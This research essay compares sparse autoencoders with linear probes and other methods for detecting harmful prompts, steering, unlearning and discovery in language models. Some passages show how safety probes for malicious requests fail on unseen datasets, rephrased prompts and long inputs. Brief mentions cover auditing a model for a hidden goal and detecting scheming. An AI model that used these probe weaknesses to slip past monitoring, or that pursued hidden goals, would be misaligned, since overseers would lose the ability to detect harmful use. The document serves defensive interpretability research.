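Linear probes do not always do so well on this kind of task. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven language models to recognise malicious prompts. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was nearly 99% or higher. On two collections of harmful prompts they had not seen, the classifiers caught only 0% to 30.5% (HarmBench) and 0.4% to 43.4% (AdvBench, which was also part of Google DeepMind's out-of-distribution test). Wang and colleagues then rewrote malicious prompts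 to make their content harmless while keeping the grammar the same. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless, so they had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

These percentages can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.999, because accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. If all six scores in the earlier example were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5 would catch none of the harmful prompts. The two groups also used different training data, layers and models. Google DeepMind's team had evened out the formatting and trained on alarming but harmless prompts, and either step could have kept its probe from learning mere phrasing. The near-perfect baseline therefore reflects one carefully prepared dataset as much as it reflects linear probes.

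Four of the eight people behind the March 2025 post later worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long prompts when trained on short ones. The harmful part of a long input may be a few lines among thousands, and averaging over the whole input dilutes it. The 2025 experiment could not have shown this, because the team had avoided alterations that added a lot of text, as these slowed its work. Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe that handle long inputs better, and Google deployed probes in Gemini. Attackers who adapt to the probes remain a problem. The paper compares probes with language models used as classifiers, not with SAEs, so it doesn't suggest that SAEs would have handled long inputs any better.

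### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A single dataset may happen to suit one method. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by assembling 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which a probe predicts, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers tested whether someone who already has the standard methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They had expected this, so they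 turned to conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. They also mislabelled up to half of the training examples, this time comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

For eight tasks they also changed the kind of data between training and testing, as Google DeepMind's team had done. SAE probes often did worse here than logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Although the concept was simple and the latent had a sensible description, the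 SAE had learned something closer to "living room, in English". This is a clear example of the distorted concepts that Smith and colleagues listed among their explanations.

The study also shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on a biology-related task when they used each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole prompt.

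One result did favour SAEs. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE latent did considerably better than logistic regression, although both were trained on the faulty labels. Google DeepMind's team had hoped for roughly this benefit, since a classifier with one latent has little capacity to learn labelling errors.

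The two studies share two authors and a family of SAEs, so they aren't fully independent. But the 113 datasets make it unlikely that the harmful-intent result was a fluke of one task. They don't show whether probing is a good way to judge SAEs.

### Would a perfect sparse autoencoder have won?

Sam Marks objected that even an optimal SAE might not have beaten linear probes on unfamiliar data. On this view, the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks considered this worth testing but thought the arguments for it "somewhat weak". Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that, in their own study, even a model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues wrote that, looking back, they were "a lot more confused" about whether an optimal SAE should win this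 comparison.

A commenter on the post asked readers to suppose that the model uses a slightly different concept from harmful intent, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the benchmark's labels almost all the time. A good SAE would find the model's concept and so score lower than a probe trained directly on the labels. The commenter suggested using the SAE to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. The model's own concepts ought to help with that, even where they differ from the labels.

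The objection applies to sparse probes but not to the reconstruction result. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe on its output would perform as well as one on the original activations. The losses of 0.048 and 0.039 are therefore evidence about these particular SAEs, even if everything Marks said is correct.

Marks also distinguished two conclusions one might draw when a simple baseline does well. The first is that the task was easier than it looked, so an SAE's success on it was less of an achievement. The second is that interpretability beats simple methods less often than one thought, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. When linear probes also revealed accidental patterns in datasets, Marks mostly shifted credit from SAEs to the probes, which counted as interpretability because the researchers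 had looked inside them to see what they responded to. But a probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless explains nothing about the model, and Marks did not count it as interpretability. By that reasoning, the harmful-intent result is evidence against the value of interpretability as a whole, and a team persuaded by it would have little reason to switch from SAEs to another interpretability method.

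Nanda replied that, as the post had said, the change of direction rested on several results. SAEs had had few successes, Nanda noted, and most of those seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. Nanda admitted that it was awkward to announce the overall change of mind together with the research behind only one part of it, but still counted the experiment as evidence. If SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. On this view, it makes little difference whether the sparse probes lost because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no concept of harmful intent.

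Marks and Nanda were mostly answering different questions. Marks's point is a good reason not to treat the result as a measurement of how well SAEs describe a model, while Nanda's is a good reason for someone who needs a detector to use a linear probe. Marks described a fair version of the experiment, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, with a language model in place of the person. On two of them, cutting eight latents down to the most relevant one raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the drop caused by the unfamiliar data.

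### How much a probing score reveals about an SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) has since audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs, which Chanin had helped write. Chanin checked whether a test gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether they track true quality on artificial data whose features are known. Two of the tests, which measure how cleanly switching off latents removes a concept, did so badly that Chanin advised against using them. One of the two ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

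The audit's most reliable test used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores for the same SAE varied by only about 0.002 between runs, but it did not reliably separate SAEs that differed in a single setting, which is the comparison developers usually need. Chanin also found that probing scores can hit a ceiling on the artificial data. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

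Sparse probing can't detect when the directions in an SAE's dictionary are wrong, because a sparse probe uses only how active each latent is. In another check, Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but pointed in the wrong direction. The probing score stayed at 0.881. In the harmful-intent experiment, only the probe on the SAE's approximation depended on the dictionary's directions.

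A good probing score is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs in which some parts were set to random values, then frozen or allowed only limited change while the rest were trained. Probes on a single latent scored 0.69 with these SAEs and 0.72 with normal ones, where guessing gives 0.50. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Chanin randomised a whole SAE and used five latents, and found a wider gap, 0.745 against 0.881 for the normal SAE. So if Google DeepMind's sparse probes had matched the linear probe, the result would have been weaker evidence for SAEs than the team supposed. *Sanity Checks* presents its findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

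In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Marks's thought experiment. They point out that when concepts overlap in a model's activations, a linear probe can have trouble reading a concept even if it is present as a direction. They calculate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, recovering them takes about 920 activations with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical layer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

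The researchers built artificial data in which the label depended on one concept, and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. A classifier given the true dictionary, and a procedure that finds the best sparse combination separately for each input, was right about 97% of the time. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time and an older method of learning dictionaries 92%. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. A better procedure for choosing latents didn't help, because the entries in the SAEs' dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions.

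A perfect dictionary can beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, at least when the label depends on a single concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues guaranteed this by design, and nobody knows whether it holds for harmful intent. Their diagnosis supports the view that SAEs lose to probes because researchers can't yet train them well enough. But it gives little reason to expect a quick fix, because the older method also failed once the number of concepts reached the thousands.

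On activations from a real model, Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. The SAE scored below the linear probe on seven of the eight datasets and matched it, within the margin of error, on the eighth. A later correction changed how the results table reports margins of error, but not the conclusions. All of these tests used text of the same kind as the training data. The researchers could not repeat their test of new combinations on a real model, because no public benchmark of ordinary text holds back known combinations of concepts from training.

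## Where sparse autoencoders have helped and where they have lost

Someone training a detector for harmful intent already knows which concept to look for and only needs the SAE to supply a match for it. Peng and colleagues point out that the best-known defeats of SAEs came on tasks of this kind, such as picking out texts about dogs, making a chatbot less sycophantic, or removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. SAEs have done well on tasks where the researcher is trying to find the relevant concepts and can't list the candidates beforehand, such as learning which properties of a headline attract readers or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. The concepts found can be familiar ones. A researcher who knows what surprise is may not have known that it predicts clicks.

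In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew the same distinction from the Google DeepMind team's experience. SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but they did worse than much simpler methods when the researchers more or less knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

The evidence that sparse autoencoders lose to other methods is stronger than the evidence that they help. Researchers can fairly easily compare methods on a concept they have already named, but it is much harder to test which method best helps them notice something unexpected.

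### Steering towards a named concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that the text moves towards some concept. The usual way is to add a direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction that stands for the concept, and $\alpha$ is the strength. With an SAE, $\mathbf{w}$ is the dictionary column of a single latent. Anthropic used the Golden Gate Bridge latent in this spirit in 2024 to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. A cheaper way to get $\mathbf{w}$ is difference-in-means: average the activations on texts that contain the concept, and subtract the average on texts that don't. This takes labelled examples but no SAE.

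Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared both with prompting and fine-tuning. They worked with two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and for each layer drew 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The model answered ordinary instructions while they steered it. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

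$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent paragraph about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores nothing. For each concept the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

Prompting averaged 0.894, far above difference-in-means at 0.239 and the SAEs at 0.165. The direction of a linear probe, the method that had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful intent, scored only 0.098, so being good at detection doesn't make a method good at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

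Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. Some latents mainly register what is in the text that the model reads, others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both. To find the second kind, they computed which 20 word-pieces a latent's dictionary column would favour if it went straight to the model's output. They then amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured

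$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those word-pieces as the next one, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that the amplified latent almost dictates the next word.

One latent active on the word "primary" had an output score of about 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, whose top words were all forms of "hair", scored 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

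Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped every latent with an output score below 0.1. The table shows their results beside those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of extra weights.

| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
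| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, weak latents dropped | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the earlier figures. But their unfiltered run had already scored higher than those figures, and at layer 31 that difference accounts for most of the gain, so something else in how the two groups ran the test must also have affected the scores. Dropping a latent presumably also drops its concept from the average, whereas the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts.

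If only a few latents steer well, it would help for those to be the ones people can understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found only a weak link between interpretability and steering, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs picked at random will steer better about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no link. They also proposed choosing latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence about the next word, which raised steering scores by about 50% compared with choosing by output score. Among the latents chosen this way, the link with interpretability disappeared. This weakens the case for valuing SAEs on the grounds that understanding a latent helps people use it.

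Wu and colleagues had suspected that a latent might fail to steer towards its label because the label was wrong. The labels on their concept list came from an automatic pipeline that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a check on the output score.

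With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums. On the concept grade alone, it nearly matched prompting, which is good evidence that the latents make the model write about what their labels describe. Prompting still scored higher overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

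Both replies to AxBench test SAEs on an easier task than AxBench did. Wu and colleagues tested whether an SAE could steer towards any concept on their list. The later papers mostly show that the latents which steer well, or which match a label well, can compete with fine-tuning. But a developer who wants a model to be more honest needs to steer towards honesty, which may not be among the 50 topics that the SAE captured best. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and one of the attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need labels.

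SAEs also did worse in a more recent comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

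### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means making a model unable to use some of its knowledge while leaving the rest alone. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models unlearn hazardous biology. (Conmy later signed the March 2025 post.) They started with 1,273 multiple-choice test questions. A model that guesses gets a quarter of these right, so they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the first model.

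They looked for latents that were often active on texts related to biological weapons but active on less than about 1% of ordinary encyclopedia text. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative number.

The researchers illustrate the method with a latent for natural selection and adaptation, and a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The model gave the right answer, A, with over 99% probability. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference. As the researchers pushed its value below about −10, A became less likely, and by −20 the model chose C with over 99% probability. Its performance on other text hardly changed. If the knowledge had been stored in this latent, setting it to zero should have been enough to remove it. The negative values seem to have replaced a right answer with a confident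 wrong one, and the model still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices.

In another check, the researchers used the biology latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed along other latents picked at random. Unlearning got much worse on one model but worked just as well on the other. In the second model, the SAE was useful for detecting biology, but the direction of the push may have hardly mattered.

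Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. Both methods could lower the hazardous-biology score to about the same level. The SAE method did more harm to the model's answers to unrelated questions on subjects such as history and computer science, but less harm to its predictions on general web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method would need major changes to either SAE training or the intervention to succeed. The SAE method also left the model's weights unchanged, so anyone able to remove the intervention could recover the knowledge.

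Later SAE methods address some of this. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one that intervenes only when a classifier flags the input, and others that edit the model's weights. They don't say which method is best, because a fair comparison would have to use the same target knowledge, the same tests of what the model retains, and the same attempts to make it relearn the target knowledge.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs tend to lose on known concepts. First, an SAE's approximation loses information, as in the harmful-intent test. Second, developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so asking for a concept in the prompt is very hard to beat. Neither reason implies that the latents are meaningless. For example, prompting would presumably beat even a perfect SAE at getting a chatbot to mention baseball.

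### Finding what nobody had named

The question-mark latent is a small example of discovery, because it revealed a flaw in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent data without anyone having to suspect punctuation first. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model the data is meant for. Since the aim is to learn about the data, a small model with a ready-made SAE is enough.

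This success may not have required an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in their datasets without one, by training a linear probe and reading the ordinary texts to which it gave the highest scores. Smith and colleagues guessed that the same method would have worked on their data.

Something similar happened in the auditing exercise that Marks mentioned. Teams looked for a model's hidden goal, and semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, proved a good baseline. The person searching has to guess at a concept before looking for it, but someone who can try guesses quickly may discover an unknown concept with a tool made for known ones. This makes the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw less clear, and it means that discovery methods need baselines as much as detection methods do.

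The best comparison with baselines comes from work on generating hypotheses about text. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Rajiv Movva, who is one of their coauthors, and others. The study starts with a large set of texts, each paired with an outcome, such as headlines with the number of readers who engaged with them, or US congressional speeches with the speaker's party. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They then select the latents that best predict the outcome and have a language model describe what the texts that activate each latent have in common. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement.

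This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, including topic models, counts of short phrases, direct prompting of a language model, and the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with the SAE-free version is the most informative because it suggests that the sparse dictionary itself helped.

Errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Once a latent has suggested a hypothesis that can be put into words, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the concept predicts the outcome. They no longer need the latent, so it doesn't matter if it missed half of the headlines about protests. A detector that missed half of the harmful requests would be useless. Discovery also requires only some of the latents to be good, while steering or detecting a particular concept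 requires a good latent for that concept.

These SAEs describe texts, though, and a good description of a set of headlines doesn't explain much about how a language model works. For that, Peng and colleagues turn to research at Anthropic that used close relatives of SAEs. A model had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active right after the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second. Experiments that changed the activations supported this. When a model added 36 and 59, the researchers found one latent for a last digit of 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50. It would have been hard to guess these steps beforehand and build a probe for each one.

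Other researchers have used SAEs to compare models and to inspect training data. One group found that the larger of two versions of the open model OLMo 2 was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another found that in data on which chatbot answers people prefer, toxic answers often won and answers that stressed environmental sustainability often lost. Nanda co-wrote a paper on SAEs as a toolkit for data analysis, which came out in December 2025, nine months after the announcement. This is consistent with the team's statement that it would keep SAEs as a tool.

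Peng and colleagues consider two replies to their position. Someone could accept their division between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, but still hold that the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to spend more on SAEs. Peng and colleagues answer by listing open questions in medicine, social science and the auditing of AI systems. That list may persuade a hospital researcher who studies clinical notes, but perhaps not a team that has to monitor a chatbot for a specific danger. The other reply is that the division is too sharp, since results on known concepts are improving, and Peng and colleagues largely agree.

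### Flaws that affect every use

Some problems don't depend on the task. The simplest is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Researchers often report this as explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always giving the average. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance. The rest may be noise, or it may include concepts that matter.

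Researchers can partly compensate for an SAE's reconstruction error. When they edit a latent, they can first compute the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and add it back afterwards, so that the edit doesn't also damage the model by discarding what the SAE missed. In studies of how latents affect one another, they can include the error as a separate item in the diagram. If that item is important, they know that the SAE has missed something relevant, but not what it is.

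Feature absorption, which stops the "starts with E" latent from activating on the word "elephant", is harder to notice, and the training formula encourages it. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with E" and $\mathbf{l}$ its direction for everything else about elephants, so that the activations on the word are $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{l}$. A dictionary with separate entries for $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{l}$ has to use both latents, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a dictionary with entries for $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{l}$ uses only the second, for a penalty of $\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second dictionary, whose "starts with E" latent now has an exception that is missing from its description.

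An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also note. This is harmless for spelling, but if a model had one latent for deception in general and another for a specific kind, the general one might not activate in cases of that kind.

An SAE may also have no latent for a concept that the model uses. Nobody can count the missing concepts in a real model, because nobody has the full list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, although researchers don't know either number for a real model. Three of the four kinds of SAE still recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

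In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about one data point in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, but missing them barely lowered the explained variance. Rare concepts may well matter most for safety, since a model might rarely do anything dangerous. Even when all features were equally common, one leading design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, a combination of wrong ones can approximate almost any data point fairly well.

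The fourth design, TopK, did much better. It uses the same number of latents for every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they weren't. But the researchers had given it the right number, which nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment on artificial data in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents used per input rose from 20 to 50.

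On activations from real models, the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks* nearly matched normal ones on other tests as well as probing. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precise edits to what a model states. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because one of the partly random baselines could still learn a good deal. It let each dictionary direction move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any concept, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of that size would have a similarity near zero. The results do show that a high interpretability score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

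Later designs have reduced some of these flaws. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own. It has no room for a separate elephant latent, so its more general latents have to cover elephants too, which makes absorption less likely. Matryoshka SAEs don't solve the problem of missing concepts, however. In the test with unequal frequencies, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three designs that did badly. It found slightly more of the moderately common concepts than the other two, but missed some of the most common.

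Smith and colleagues themselves tried to eliminate latents that are active too often to mean anything specific. The usual penalty limits only the average frequency, so a set of 50 latents in which one is active on half of all words and the rest are never active receives the same penalty as a set in which each is active on 1% of words. They added a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency, which in this example is 50 times as large for the first set as for the second. The change largely eliminated the over-active latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Other researchers have changed the training data so that rare concepts appear more often. Each of these remedies addresses one flaw, and none has produced an SAE known to find all of a real model's concepts.

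### The October 2026 survey

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating four questions as one. The questions are whether an SAE recovers the true concepts, whether people can describe its latents accurately, whether the model uses those latents to compute its answers, and whether they help with a task. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to another. In one of the survey's examples, an edit changes a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. That may be enough for someone who only needs to control the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its original answer.

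They conclude that an SAE's usefulness depends on the goal, the baseline, the information each method receives and the procedure around the SAE. For example, amplifying the latents that represent Italian can help a chatbot reply in Italian, while removing the same latents can help a search engine match an Italian question with an English document. Small details of a test can also matter. In one study of sentiment, an SAE-based method improved a score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another.

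Lamsiyah and colleagues don't rank SAEs against other methods overall, and they say many published comparisons differ in too many ways to show what caused a gap in performance. Their practical advice is close to the division Peng and colleagues proposed. A researcher who wants to predict a known property should start with a well-tuned probe, and one who wants to control a model's output should try directions taken straight from the activations before trying an SAE. They find an SAE "more compelling" when the same detailed vocabulary of concepts can be used for discovery or for many different questions, or when someone has shown that it is more precise or needs fewer resources than the alternatives.

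## How opportunity cost can rank a working method low

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work well for at least one purpose, finding concepts that nobody had listed beforehand. A team can accept this and still be right to work on something else. The choice should depend on how much another month of work would add to each line of research, which can be very different from how much each has produced so far.

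### Total value and marginal value

The total value of a line of research is everything the people working on it produce together. Its marginal value is what one more person would add.

In an invented example, $n$ researchers working on method X produce $20\sqrt{n}$ units of useful results, and $n$ researchers working on method Y produce $8\sqrt{n}$. With equal staffing, X yields two and a half times as much as Y. If 36 people already work on X and one works on Y, a newcomer would raise X's output from 120 to about 121.7, or Y's from 8 to about 11.3. The newcomer should join Y, because that adds about 3.3 units and joining X adds about 1.7, even though X is the better method.

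Some of the people already on X should move too. If four of them switch, X loses about 6.9 units and Y gains about 9.9.

| People on X | People on Y | Output of X | Output of Y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 0 | 121.7 | 0 | 121.7 |
| 36 | 1 | 120.0 | 8.0 | 128.0 |
| 32 | 5 | 113.1 | 17.9 | 131.0 |
| 16 | 21 | 80.0 | 36.7 | 116.7 |
| 0 | 37 | 0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

With 36 people on X, we should move people from X to Y, even though X works at least as well as Y. But only four should move, because if a fifth did, X would lose slightly more than Y gained. Someone who gives this advice in public can't control how many people follow it, and if 20 did, the total would fall to 116.7, which is lower than if nobody had moved.

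The example assumes diminishing returns: each extra person adds less than the one before, perhaps because the first researchers take the easiest problems. If every researcher added 20 units on X and 8 on Y, however many colleagues they had, each move from X to Y would lose 12 units. So someone who thinks SAEs are one good idea away from a breakthrough could agree that the field is crowded and still want more people in it.

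Neglect raises the marginal value of work in an area because easy discoveries remain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this argument in December 2025, when it wrote that it was "much easier to have massive impact in reasoning model interpretability" than in sparse autoencoders. Reasoning models are the "thinking" models that the team had named as a new direction in March. But some areas are neglected because they aren't worth much. If $n$ people on Y produced only $3\sqrt{n}$ units, the second person would add 1.2, and the newcomer would add more by joining the crowd on X.

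Researchers also differ in what they can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's team could produce 6 units a year by studying SAEs or 9 by studying the company's newest models. A university group without access to those models could produce 5 units on SAEs or 1 on the newest models. The company's team is better at both, but the two groups together produce 7 units if the company's team studies SAEs and the university group studies the newest models, and 14 if they swap. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it implies that each group should do the work in which its lead is largest or its lag is smallest. Google DeepMind's team said that when choosing projects, it considers its access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power.

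### The team's effort and the field's

The team explained its decision on SAEs in the same December statement. It wrote that it had not thought the technique useless, but that "it didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

That explanation uses a fact about the whole field to account for one team's decision. If too many people work on SAEs, another month of anyone's work on them probably adds little, including this team's. But whether the field has too many people is a separate question from whether this team should leave. The team might be better at SAE research than anyone else, in which case it should be the last to leave an overcrowded field. Or the field could have the right number of people, and the team should still switch to studying its company's newest models because nobody outside the company can.

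The team can judge well whether its own effort is better spent elsewhere, and after some months it can compare results. By December, Google DeepMind's team believed that its new approach had "already shown itself to be more promising". Outsiders can read what the team published before and after the change, but they can't know what the same people would have achieved with another year on SAEs.

The claim about the field needs much more evidence: how many people work on SAEs, how quickly the returns fall as more join, what those people could do instead, and whether they want the same things. Only the number of people is easy to estimate. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates in its entry *Sparse Coding* that the equivalent of 50–100 full-time researchers work on SAEs and similar methods. Its estimate for pragmatic interpretability, which applies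 simple tools such as probes directly to safety problems, is 30–60.

These figures don't show whether the field has over-invested. If both lines of work had square-root returns, with multipliers $a$ and $b$ like the 20 and 8 above, the best way to divide $n$ and $m$ people between them would satisfy

$$\frac{a}{b} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}.$$

With 50 people on sparse coding and 60 on pragmatic work, the division would be ideal if sparse coding were about 0.9 times as productive at equal staffing. With 100 and 30, it would have to be about 1.8 times as productive. Nobody has measured that ratio or shown that returns follow a square root. The survey's categories also overlap. Its sparse coding entry includes a paper Nanda co-wrote on interpreting what chat training changes in a model, and that work is closer to using SAE-like tools than to studying them.

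The team's best evidence is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It said that in roughly the first six months it learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. It found designs with better reconstruction scores, but couldn't tell what a better score meant for anything else. It learned far more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks.

The low returns may mean that too many people were doing the same thing and some should leave, or that people were pursuing the wrong measure and should stay with the method but work on something else within it. The team drew both conclusions. It blamed its slow progress on "significant tactical errors", and said it was still excited about SAE research aimed at finding evidence that a model is scheming, though this work was "not very neglected".

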